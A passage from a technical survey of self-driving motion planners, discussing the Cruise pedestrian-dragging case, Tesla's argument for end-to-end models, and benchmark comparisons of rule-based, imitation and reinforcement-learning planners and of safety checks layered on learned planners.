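A better rule would require the vehicle to stay still after hitting what may be a person until someone confirms that it is safe to move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Remote staff connected to the vehicle within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Such a rule would have had little downside in this case, though engineers would still need exceptions for a vehicle stopped somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing.

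Adding the rule after the crash is easier than knowing beforehand that it is missing. Cruise staff described tracking the pedestrian in this situation as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But to write the rule, engineers need only consider that a person might be under the vehicle after a collision, however they got there. They don't need to predict that a Nissan will throw someone into the next lane.

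The commissioned reports may understate Cruise's failings. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favourably as possible. But the reports also contain findings that reflect badly on Cruise, such as Exponent's conclusion that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

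### Tesla's case against writing down values

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gives a broader reason to expect missing or conflicting rules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla used to build its driving software in separate modules because they were easier to debug, but this difficulty led the company to replace them with an end-to-end model.

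Elluswamy used the example of a large puddle in a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). An engineer could write one rule against entering the oncoming lane and another against driving through puddles. When a puddle fills the vehicle's lane, the two rules conflict. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and whether enough of the oncoming lane is visible to tell. Elluswamy calls this a "tiny trolley problem" and argues that a planner has to consider the whole scene rather than apply independent rules.

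Elluswamy also argues that dividing the software into modules discards useful information. For example, when geese stand on the road, the movement of their legs helps to show whether they intend to cross. In a modular system, an engineer would have to decide in advance to pass leg movements from perception to prediction, whereas an end-to-end model can learn to use them directly from camera images. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he believes that models trained on human driving "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

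The usual reply is that engineers need to write down only a small core of safety rules, not every value. A learned model can decide whether avoiding a puddle is worthwhile, while a rule checks whether entering the oncoming lane is safe. Suppose the detour takes four seconds at 10 m/s, and oncoming cars drive at no more than 15 m/s. In that time the ego vehicle covers 40 metres and an unseen car could cover 60, so the vehicle needs at least 100 metres of visibly clear road. This check does not depend on how much anyone wants to avoid the puddle.

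Koopman and colleagues make a similar case for RSS, arguing that a safety envelope (a set of limits the vehicle must stay within) can ensure safety even if developers have not fully validated the rest of the system. But their analysis of friction shows how much this depends on choosing the right limits.

Elluswamy's argument is therefore strongest for everyday trade-offs, but it still applies when engineers write only a small core of safety rules. Someone still has to choose the maximum speed to assume for an unseen car, the acceptable risk from hidden pedestrians and the order in which to relax rules when a crash is unavoidable. Most engineers would also have included Cruise's rule for moving after a collision in that core.

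Learning from drivers does not avoid these choices, because a model can copy habits its developers would not want, such as speeding. Developers also make value judgements when they select training data or write a reward, as DriveRL's engineers did.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts part of the argument for learning. He told Understanding AI that nobody can list variables sufficient for good driving. But he considers a single undivided model "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Separate modules let Waymo test, for example, whether the system has found every object it should. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Thirumalai, also at Waymo, warned in August 2026 that even the largest AI models still hallucinate and that a vehicle on the road cannot refresh a bad answer.

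### Which failures a learned planner would share

Some of the failures above come from missing or false information, which would also mislead a learned planner using the same perception. These failures do not count against written rules, so the table separates their causes from the others.

| Cause of the failure | Learned planner with the same perception |
|---|---|
| Changing labels erase an object's movement | Shared, if it receives the same object history |
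| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Avoidable, if its training includes jaywalkers |
| One-second suppression of braking | Avoidable, unless developers add the same delay |
| Less grip than expected | Shared |
| A person hidden behind a parked car | Shared |
| Worst-case limits block every movement | Avoidable, if it learns how people negotiate |
| Tracking loses a person after a collision | Shared |
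| A rule to pull over after a side impact | Avoidable, but recordings contain few examples of what to do instead |

An explicit constraint can make a crash less severe even when one of its assumptions is false. In the example with poor grip, the ego vehicle kept the RSS gap of 56.5 metres and hit the front car at 11 m/s. A learned planner that copied a common human gap of 1.5 seconds would be only 30 metres behind and, with the same response and braking, would hit the front car at nearly 17 m/s.

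An end-to-end model might also avoid some failures that the table marks as shared, because it does not have to reduce each object to a label. In Tempe, such a model might have kept track of the woman's sideways movement even if it could not classify her reliably. It might equally have failed to respond to her, and the crash investigation provides no evidence either way.

Written assumptions are easier to find and change after a failure than learned ones. Uber's engineers could find the part of their design that ignored jaywalking and add crossing as a possible goal. Developers of a learned planner would have to test whether it had learned a similar assumption, retrain it, and check that its driving had not become worse in other situations. DriveZero's driving did become slightly worse in other situations after training on unusual scenes.

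## Which kind of planner does better in tests on unfamiliar roads?

A rule-based planner clearly outscored learned ones on the nuPlan benchmark in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scores 15 ways of following its lane and picks the best. It averaged 93 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic, while PlanCNN, the best learned planner, averaged 73 and 72. The 1,118 test scenarios mostly covered ordinary driving on familiar roads.

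Researchers have since tested PDM-Closed and newer learned planners on rare events, in new cities and in work zones. PDM-Closed usually did better than planners trained by imitation, but its scores fell to between 42 and 54. In the new cities, a planner trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than PDM-Closed because it got much further along its route, but it also caused more collisions when other traffic reacted to it.

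### Rare events on familiar streets

Recordings rarely contain crashes or pedestrians who step out without warning. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, therefore added such events to nuPlan scenes. Their benchmark, interPlan, has 80 scenarios, ten of each kind. In five of the eight kinds, the vehicle meets a construction zone, a crash site, a jaywalker, a parked vehicle it can squeeze past, or a parked vehicle it can pass only by using the oncoming lane. The other three require lane changes in light, medium or dense traffic. None of the learned planners had trained on these scenarios.

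PDM-Closed scored 42. The best learned planners, PDM-Open and DTPP, each scored 25. GameFormer scored 11, down from 75 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios. The learned planners that did worst output a path directly, whereas DTPP uses a learned cost to choose among sampled trajectories.

Much of PDM-Closed's lead came from the three groups of lane-change scenarios. It never reached the required lane, but it scored 62 in each group because it kept driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one. DTPP reached the required lane in a third of these scenarios but left the drivable area in 40%, and it scored between 34 and 40. In the other five kinds of scenario, PDM-Closed averaged 30, PDM-Open 23 and DTPP 18.

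With only ten scenarios of each kind, chance can affect the ranking. In the jaywalker scenarios, PDM-Open scored 56 and PDM-Closed scored 48, although PDM-Open receives no information about other road users and so could not have been responding to the pedestrians. At crash sites, DTPP scored 18, while PDM-Closed stopped behind the wrecked cars and scored zero because interPlan gives no points to a vehicle that gets stuck.

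PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, but engineers can remove this limitation. Ghosh and colleagues, who developed the language-based planner LAD, also built RAD, a rule-based planner that extends PDM-Closed. RAD searches for new paths at every step, considers adjacent lanes, and reduces the penalties for leaving its lane when something blocks the way. It scored 72 on interPlan, compared with 40 for LAD, the best learned planner in their comparison.

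This result shows that rules can handle many of these events, but the events were no longer unfamiliar to the engineers. Tests on interPlan had already shown what PDM-Closed could not do, and Ghosh and colleagues checked their improvements on interPlan scenarios outside the test set. RAD also takes some of its candidate trajectories from recordings of human driving. A fairer test of how rules handle unexpected events would use events that engineers had not seen when they designed the planner.

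### Five cities outside the training data

Canevaro and colleagues tested five planners in Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The learned planners were trained only on nuPlan, which was recorded in four other cities. The test scenes include parking areas and have far more pedestrians and cyclists than typical nuPlan scenes.

The 1,182 scenarios come from drone recordings, which can show people whom a parked van would hide from a car's sensors. In each scenario, the planner drove one recorded car, the ego vehicle, for 15 seconds. The researchers discarded scenarios in which this car had an at-fault collision, left the road or made too little progress when it replayed the human driver's path.

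PlanTF, Diffusion Planner and PLUTO learned by imitation, and CaRL by reinforcement learning in simulation. PLUTO also refines its output with a rule-based step, so it is not a purely learned planner. Each cell of the table gives the number for replayed traffic first, then the number for reactive traffic. Progress is the distance covered as a percentage of the human driver's.

| Planner | nuPlan score | New-city score | Scenarios without an at-fault collision (%) | Progress (%) |
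|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 / 92.12 | 48.07 / 49.95 | 89.25 / 90.10 | 50.21 / 53.03 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 / 76.95 | 34.00 / 49.44 | 86.04 / 83.76 | 36.22 / 58.71 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 / 82.80 | 37.49 / 49.39 | 78.93 / 71.99 | 48.65 / 74.33 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 / 92.06 | 36.74 / 63.03 | 88.98 / 89.33 | 39.14 / 60.57 |
| CaRL | 93.87 / 93.12 | 72.57 / 70.27 | 89.25 / 84.43 | 83.29 / 84.12 |

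Four of the planners scored between 89 and 94 on nuPlan with replayed traffic, but between 36 and 73 in the new cities. PLUTO had the largest fall in a single city, from 92.88 to 11.94 in Sindelfingen. Diffusion Planner fell from 89.87 to 21.50 in Munich, which Canevaro and colleagues attribute to complex pedestrian encounters missing from the training data. It also scored only 36.80 in San Francisco, so its low scores were not confined to Europe.

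The comparison between rules and imitation depends on whether the surrounding traffic reacts to the planner. With replayed traffic, the rule-based PDM-Closed was well ahead of the learned planners PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, but with reactive traffic all three scored between 49 and 50. Diffusion Planner caused a collision in 28% of the reactive scenarios, compared with 10% for PDM-Closed, but it got considerably further, so their totals were similar.

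Sindelfingen, a town near Stuttgart, strongly affects the overall result because it supplies 490 of the 1,182 scenarios. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scored 27.22 there, while Diffusion Planner scored 49.16 and CaRL 73.51. In the other four cities combined, PDM-Closed averaged 62.8 and CaRL 71.9, so CaRL's lead shrinks from 24.5 points overall to about 9 without Sindelfingen. In Munich, PDM-Closed and CaRL scored almost the same, at 57.02 and 57.59.

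### Collisions and progress

PDM-Closed scored poorly mainly because it often hardly moved. With replayed traffic, it covered less than 20% of the human driver's distance in a third of the scenarios, which normally reduces a scenario's score to zero. CaRL made too little progress in 9% of the scenarios. Each planner caused collisions in about 11%.

With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions in 90.10% of scenarios and CaRL in 84.43%. That corresponds to about 117 scenarios with an at-fault collision for PDM-Closed and 184 for CaRL. The difference would be too large to dismiss as chance if the scenarios were independent, but they are not entirely independent, because the recordings overlap in time and the same few seconds of traffic can appear several times with a different car as the ego vehicle.

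Counting collisions per scenario also favours a planner that stays still, since a stationary vehicle rarely causes one. A rough correction is to divide the percentage of scenarios with a collision by the percentage of the human driver's distance that the planner covered. With reactive traffic, this gives $9.90/53.03 = 0.187$ for PDM-Closed and $15.57/84.12 = 0.185$ for CaRL, which is practically the same. With replayed traffic, CaRL does better, at 0.129 compared with 0.214 for PDM-Closed.

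CaRL does at least as well as PDM-Closed on risk per kilometre, but no better on collisions per scenario. Which measure is more useful depends on the purpose. A passenger who needs to cross the city cares about risk per kilometre. But if the vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle and can safely wait for help, having fewer collisions per scenario may matter more than covering distance.

The scenarios also differ in what a planner must do. In one, CaRL used the opposite lane to pass a parked vehicle, which most of the other planners failed to do. In another, it entered the opposite lane to avoid a pedestrian. Every planner failed in the densest traffic shown by Canevaro and colleagues.

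### Disturbed controls

In their tests of recovery from drift, Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the controls with two kinds of random noise. In one, each disturbance is independent of the last, like jitter. In the other, a disturbance lingers and keeps pushing the vehicle the same way. The lingering noise $x$ follows

$$dx = -\theta x\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $W$ supplies the randomness, $\sigma$ sets its strength and $\theta = 2$ per second pulls the disturbance back towards zero.

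At the strongest setting, $\sigma$ is 1.5 for acceleration, and the independent noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s². The lingering noise settles at a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\theta} = 0.75$ m/s², half as large, but it lowered every planner's nuPlan score with replayed traffic more than the independent noise did.

| Planner | No noise | Strong independent noise | Strong lingering noise |
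|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 42.69 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 87.08 |

The theory of compounding errors predicts this pattern. Independent errors partly cancel out, whereas errors in the same direction carry the vehicle away from the positions in its training data. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane and crossed into oncoming traffic. The imitation planners' performance fell sharply even though their training had included artificially displaced positions. PDM-Closed's performance fell less because it keeps steering back to the centre of its lane. The smallest drop was for CaRL, whose training had included recovering from its own mistakes.

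The scores reported by Canevaro and colleagues do not clearly support their claim that noise compounds the difficulty of new cities. With strong lingering noise and replayed traffic, all five planners lost a smaller share of their score in the new cities than on nuPlan, perhaps because they were already failing many of the new-city scenarios without noise. PDM-Closed lost 15% in the new cities and 24% on nuPlan, while Diffusion Planner lost 20% in the new cities and 41% on nuPlan.

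### Work zones

Roadworks test a different weakness, because cones and barriers can contradict the map. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed work zones from dashcam videos as simulated scenes. To check each reconstruction, it replayed the human driver's path in the simulator and kept the scene only if the path scored above 90. This left 2,201 scenes from 17 US cities.

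Every planner was trained or developed on fleet recordings of mostly normal driving. The table compares PDM-Closed with three imitation planners, including a version of PLUTO without its rule-based step. PDM-Closed beat these purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points with replayed traffic and by 13 to 36 points with reactive traffic. With its rule-based step, PLUTO scored slightly higher than PDM-Closed.

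| Planner | Score, replayed | Score, reactive | Collisions, replayed | Left the drivable area, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 53.0 | 53.7 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| PLUTO, learned part only | 32.7 | 40.3 | 10.5% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion Planner | 24.0 | 31.3 | 51.8% | 30.9% |
| PlanTF | 17.7 | 18.0 | 4.3% | 18.0% |

PDM-Closed had the fewest collisions, but it left the drivable area in more than a quarter of the scenes. This test counts only the lanes close to the human driver's route as drivable, since workers often place cones to guide traffic out of its usual lane. A planner that follows the centre of the mapped lane can therefore fail while driving on a mapped lane. When the researchers counted every mapped lane as drivable, PDM-Closed's failure rate dropped to 9.4%, because in many of the failed scenes it had followed its written rule correctly but with an outdated map.

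Other traffic contributed little to the difficulty. When Ghosh and colleagues removed all moving road users, PDM-Closed's score rose only from 53.0 to 56.4. Diffusion Planner still hit stationary objects in 35.7% of the scenes, a serious failure for a planner that receives the exact position of every cone and barrier.

When the researchers trained PlanTF on work zones from up to 17 cities, its score rose to roughly match Diffusion Planner's but stayed far below PDM-Closed's. Data from ten cities produced most of the improvement, which suggests that variety between cities matters.

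The selection of scenes limits what these scores show about emergencies. A correct reconstruction can fail the selection test because the human driver braked hard or passed close to another car, so the remaining scenes probably underrepresent the most dangerous moments. The simulated scenes also contain no traffic-light information. Nobody tested a reinforcement-learning planner such as CaRL on them, so the work-zone results support only a comparison between rules and imitation.

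### Textbook planners and a camera model

All these tests gave the planners object positions from the simulator. Look instead ran his sixteen textbook planners on UniAD's camera-based perception, which missed some objects and made some wrong forecasts, and compared them with UniAD's own learned planner.

In HUGSIM, a run ends when the vehicle collides with something, leaves its route or completes it. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average quality of driving, so a vehicle that drives perfectly for half the route scores 50 out of 100.

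Across 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0. Of the textbook planners, whose rules are written by hand, nine scored higher and seven lower. The best, which finds a path with hybrid A* and then optimises the controls, scored 41.8. A similar planner that uses RRT* to find the path scored 41.0, and the weakest textbook planner scored 26.2.

Picking the best of sixteen planners after a test tends to exaggerate its lead. Given the reported margins of error, if all sixteen were no better than UniAD's planner, the top scorer would typically still appear to gain two or three points by chance. The actual gain was 9.7 points, and two planners gained about that much. Look had not tuned any of the sixteen for HUGSIM.

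The size of the gain depended on what the other cars did. The figures after the ± sign are standard errors.

| Inserted car | Gain from the textbook planner | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | 9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
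| None | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the ego vehicle | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

A standing car is the easiest case for a search, because it can plan a path around the car. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. Against cars that steer at the ego vehicle, explicit planning brought no benefit. UniAD did not predict that those cars would turn, so a collision test based on its forecasts could not detect the danger in time. In some of these scenarios the textbook planner did worse because it drove more slowly and was not yet past when the other car arrived.

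Look checked whether the textbook planner did better simply because it was more cautious. It accelerated more slowly, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. But its gain was largest, at 14.6 points, in the scenarios where both planners drove at similar speeds. It gained only 4 points where it was much slower, so caution alone does not explain the result.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, which Look takes as evidence that the planner was at fault rather than the perception. In 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause is unclear. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner avoided hitting a car but did not finish the route. Even the 31 runs are an imperfect comparison, because the two planners steered the vehicle to different places, where the cameras recorded different images.

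To separate the two causes further, researchers would need to run the same scenarios with exact object positions, which Look did not do. If a textbook planner then avoided most of the 131 crashes, perception would be the main problem. If it still crashed, better cameras or vision networks would not be enough.

A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, about three points more than the best textbook planner. WA-JEPA did better in the easy and medium scenarios, but the textbook planner led by 34.8 to 30.6 in those labelled hard. WA-JEPA has its own perception, so the scores compare complete systems and do not show which planner is better. Testing a textbook planner with WA-JEPA's perception would be more informative.

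### What else could explain the scores

A planner has an advantage if it is designed to optimize what the benchmark scores. PDM-Closed scores its candidates with a close copy of nuPlan's formula, and CaRL's reward also promotes progress, safety and comfort. Imitation planners are trained to resemble human drivers, which is not quite what the benchmark measures, and this mismatch may explain some of their deficit on nuPlan.

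This advantage does not fully explain the results. PDM-Closed and CaRL both have goals that fit the formula, yet PDM-Closed lost almost half its score in the new cities. Look also tested a textbook planner on nuPlan that follows the planned route and uses its own cost function. The planner scored 90.0 on the standard scenarios with replayed traffic, 2.8 points below PDM-Closed. It did not contain a copy of the formula, but it had some of the same advantage because Look had tuned the planner's weights against the official score on 84 training scenarios.

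Accurate object positions especially help explicit planners, because their collision tests depend on them. Of these researchers, only Look removed this advantage. The textbook planner still won, but he tested only one perception model, from 2023, and its learned planner may be weaker than newer ones. The textbook planner also benefited because HUGSIM's rules do not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. A planner can therefore earn full marks for passing a standing car on the left, even though this might be illegal.

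Canevaro and colleagues loosened several of nuPlan's limits for the new cities. They let a vehicle stray 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3, and cut the minimum time to collision from 1 second to half a second. Some loosening was justified, because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original limits and about 90 under the new ones. But 3 metres is almost the width of a lane, and the looser limit on driving against traffic may also have favoured CaRL, which sometimes drove in the opposite lane. The human scores don't show whether stricter limits would have changed the order of the planners.

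Simulated traffic can make a planner look worse or better than it is. Replayed cars may drive into the ego vehicle's path. Reactive cars in nuPlan follow the same kind of formula that PDM-Closed uses to follow traffic, which may favor that planner. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 ordinary nuPlan scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20, the simulator had started the vehicle in an unsafe position or made an object appear suddenly in front of it. In another eight, the simulated cars behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. The simulator therefore contributed to more than half of these apparent planning failures.

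The controller, the software that turns a trajectory into steering and acceleration, also affects the results. When Ghosh and colleagues gave LAD a more accurate controller, its nuPlan score rose from 78.40 to 82.47 without any change to the planner. CaRL avoids this source of error by outputting its controls directly. PDM-Closed simulates the controller before choosing a trajectory, so it can compensate for some of the error. Imitation planners that do neither may lose a few points because of controller error rather than poor planning.

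The learned planners in the 2023 and 2024 tests are several generations old, and so is PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner used in most of these studies. RAD's result on interPlan suggests that a better rule-based planner could have scored higher in the new cities or the work zones, where failing to change lanes was often the problem. Nobody has tested the newest learned planners in those settings under the same conditions.

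### Rules, imitation and reinforcement learning

The evidence favors rules over imitation most strongly for avoiding collisions when the simulator supplies object positions. PDM-Closed caused fewer collisions than PlanTF and Diffusion Planner in the new cities and the work zones, whether or not traffic reacted. However, its advantage in overall score disappeared in the new cities when traffic reacted. The three studies of rare events, new cities and work zones also rely mainly on this one planner, so they are not three independent tests of rules in general. Look adds other explicit planners, but their HUGSIM scores span nearly 16 points, more than the roughly 10-point gap between the best of them and UniAD's planner.

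Only Canevaro and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning in these conditions. CaRL, the reinforcement-learning planner, beat both purely imitative planners on overall score, collisions and progress, with wide margins on score and progress, and it handled disturbed controls far better. This is good evidence that the failures of imitation planners are not inherent to learned planners, but weaker evidence about why CaRL succeeded. CaRL differs from the others in its reward, its closed-loop practice and its direct control of the vehicle, and Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences. Training the same network with each method would be a better test, ideally with several reinforcement-learning planners.

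None of these tests evaluates the guarantees that engineers can prove with RSS or online verification. PDM-Closed relies on a single forecast for each road user and has no fail-safe trajectory that accounts for everything road users could do. It caused a collision in about a tenth of the new-city scenarios, even though the simulator gave it every road user's accurate position. A planner that allowed for more possible movements might have avoided some of those collisions, but it would probably have covered even less than half the distance that the human drivers did.

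## Can a safety check or a fallback make a learned planner safe?

In the new-city tests with reactive traffic, the learned planners drove farther, while the rule-based PDM-Closed caused fewer collisions. Engineers can try to combine these strengths by having a learned model propose a trajectory and a separate safety check accept, correct or replace it. In one simulation, such a check prevented 95% of a learned planner's collisions. But a check usually relies on the same perception as the planner, and it can help only while a safe alternative still exists.

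### Accepting or correcting the learned plan

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) trained a planner by imitation on 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, then placed a layer of rules between the planner and the vehicle's controls. The layer first tests whether a car could physically follow the planner's trajectory. It then checks for traffic violations, such as running a red light or leaving the drivable surface. Finally, it compares the planned positions with the forecast positions of other road users and rejects plans that would hit them or come too close. A trajectory that passes every test goes to the controls unchanged.

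If a test fails, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane while keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance from the car ahead or making an emergency stop. It runs the same tests on these and chooses

$$\tau = \arg\min_{\tau^i \in F} \lVert \bar{\tau} - \tau^i \rVert,$$

where $\bar{\tau}$ is the learned trajectory and $F$ is the set of alternatives that passed. The correction is therefore as small as the available alternatives allow. The method needs at least one alternative that passes.

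Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recordings not used in training. Other cars could slow down for the ego vehicle but stayed on their recorded paths.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Learned planner alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much slower than the human | 213.9 | 277.0 |

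The check reduced collisions by 95%, from one every 11 miles with the learned planner alone, but that still left one every 217 miles. These figures count passing within 5 centimetres of something as a collision. The planner made many obvious mistakes for the check to catch, such as cutting corners and treating buses as if they were the size of cars. A better planner would make fewer such mistakes, and the check might catch a smaller share of the rest.

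The check also caught cases where the planner failed to give way to oncoming cars near traffic lights. Vitelli and colleagues attribute this fault to the artificial displacements they had used in training to teach the planner to recover from drift.

They then drove the system for more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control for 7.9% of the driving time, so it was a regular part of the driving, not just an emergency measure. The distance is too short to measure safety, because at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a vehicle would have about a 50% chance of completing 150 miles without a collision.

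A check can also repair a plan by optimising it. An optimiser can enforce hard constraints, but it needs a good starting guess, and finding one can take most of the computing time. In *PILOT*, Pulver, Eiras and colleagues (2020) began with a slow two-stage planner that solves a simplified problem to get a guess, then refines it under constraints on collisions, road edges, speed and steering. They trained a network to imitate the finished plans, using DAgger with the slow planner as the expert, and used the network to supply the starting guess.

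On the test problems that both versions solved, this cut the average planning time from 0.87 to 0.12 seconds, with almost no loss in quality as measured by the planner's own cost function. PILOT keeps improving the learned plan until the optimiser converges, whereas SafetyNet looks for the safe plan closest to the learned one. Such an optimiser cannot easily move a plan from one side of an obstacle to the other, so the network may still determine on which side the vehicle passes.

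The constraints hold only if the optimiser converges. Starting from the network's guess, the optimiser solved 96.8% of the problems that the slow planner could solve. It solved 95.3% when the starting guess was to keep the current speed and heading, so the network mainly made planning faster. If the optimiser fails, the vehicle needs another plan. A plan that meets the constraints can still lead to a collision if other traffic does not move as predicted.

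### Letting rules choose among learned proposals

Many learned planners produce several trajectories, each with a confidence score. PLUTO, one of the planners in the new-city tests, uses rules to help choose among them. According to *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025), PLUTO simulates how the vehicle would follow each trajectory and scores the result for comfort, compliance with traffic rules and time to collision. It then combines this score with the model's confidence. This selection step can reject a bad trajectory, but if every trajectory runs into a stopped car, it cannot add one that goes around the car.

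*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) introduced Diffusion Planner and added a similar rule-based step without tuning that step's parameters. One version of FlowDrive, another planner that generates trajectories from noise, creates more varied proposals and selects among them. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists both planners' scores on nuPlan's standard scenarios.

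| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, rules only | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| Diffusion Planner, learned part only | 89.87 | 82.38 |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | 94.26 | 92.90 |
| FlowDrive, learned part only | 91.21 | 85.37 |
| FlowDrive with varied proposals and selection | 94.81 | 92.96 |

Adding rules raised Diffusion Planner's score by 4.4 points with replayed traffic and 10.5 with reactive traffic. But with reactive traffic, both combined planners scored less than one point above PDM-Closed, which has no learned planner. The rules also measure much the same things as the nuPlan score, so some improvement was to be expected.

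Results on rare events are similar. On interPlan, the benchmark with crash sites and jaywalkers, *FlowDrive* (2025) reports a score of 42.87 for PLUTO with its rules, about the same as PDM-Closed. PLUTO also needed its rule-based step to match PDM-Closed in the work-zone tests. Adding rules clearly helped these planners, but mostly brought them up to the level that rules reached alone. In the new cities, however, PLUTO with its rules clearly beat PDM-Closed with reactive traffic but fell behind it with replayed traffic.

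### Choosing between complete planners

Le Large and colleagues developed Mosaic, which runs PDM-Closed and the version of FlowDrive with selection side by side. At each step, both planners propose a trajectory. A shared check projects other road users forward at their current speed and direction, and rejects any proposal that would cause a collision within 2 seconds. An arbiter then scores the remaining proposals and carries out the better one. If the check rejects both, the vehicle makes an emergency stop that does not have to pass the check, braking in a straight line at 8 m/s².

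The arbiter's score is

$$S = S_{\text{coll}}\, S_{\text{road}}\, S_{\text{dir}}\, G_{\text{prog}} \cdot \frac{7\,S_{\text{ttc}} + 5\,S_{\text{prog}} + 2\,S_{\text{comf}}}{14}.$$

All the terms lie between 0 and 1. The first three penalise collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic, and $G_{\text{prog}}$ penalises standing still. The fraction combines time to collision, progress and comfort. $S_{\text{road}}$ is the share of planned positions that lie on the road, so a plan that partly leaves the road gets a lower score but is not ruled out. Suppose the fraction is 0.6 for a plan that stays on the road and 0.9 for a plan with a tenth of its positions off the road. If all their other terms are 1, the second plan scores higher, with 0.81 against 0.60.

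On the standard nuPlan scenarios, Mosaic scored 95.56 with replayed traffic and 94.18 with reactive traffic, slightly more than either of its planners. Further tests with reactive traffic separate the effect of the check from that of combining planners.

| Set-up | At-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive with selection, original | 25 | 32 |
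| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive with selection and the shared check | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 17 |

Adding the safety check reduced collisions, while adding a second planner had no visible effect on them. Both planners already had a built-in check, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard as the added one. Combining the planners reduced complete failures, probably because one planner could often make progress when the other could not.

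A second planner is less useful as a backup if both fail in the same situations. PDM-Closed failed the shared check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive in 0.37%. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about 0.0017% of steps. Both actually failed in 0.12%, about 70 times as often. Some moments are dangerous whichever planner is driving, and the check judges both planners by the same forecast.

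Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions. They attributed ten to simulator errors that no planner could overcome and two to mistakes in assigning blame. The other four resulted from the simple forecast and noisy perception.

Mosaic's largest gain was on interPlan, where it scored 54.10, compared with 44.05 for FlowDrive with selection and 42.68 for PDM-Closed. At crash sites, each planner scored zero on its own, but Mosaic scored 29.80. It can switch planners at every step, so it may have scored by starting a manoeuvre with one planner and finishing it with the other. There were only ten crash-site scenarios, each worth at most 100 points, so Mosaic must have scored in at least three but could have scored zero in the other seven.

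More than half of Mosaic's overall lead over FlowDrive came from lane changes in medium and dense traffic, where it scored 62 and 63. PDM-Closed scored almost the same there, and the earlier interPlan tests showed that it did so by driving safely in the wrong lane. Mosaic may have earned some of its points the same way. In construction zones, Mosaic scored about 18, no better than its planners.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reverses the usual arrangement by making the learned policy the fallback. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its proposals score zero, and then a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over. This could help when PDM-Closed is stuck behind an obstacle. But the learned policy then has control in the situations that the rules could not handle, and it tends to adapt too closely to the simulated drivers it trained with. The system therefore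 simulates several of the policy's preferred actions for one second each and scores them before it acts.

### Relying more on rules in unfamiliar scenes

Mosaic treats its planners the same way in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, instead give rules more influence when a scene is unlike the training data. A rule-based planner and a learned planner both assess the same set of candidate trajectories. The rule-based planner ranks its rules, with avoiding collisions first and staying on the road second, and turns the results into probabilities $p_k$. For each candidate $k$, the learned planner estimates how much evidence $n_k$ the training data provide that a human would drive that way. RuleFuser adds the two:

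$$\beta_k = N_{\text{prior}}\, p_k + n_k.$$

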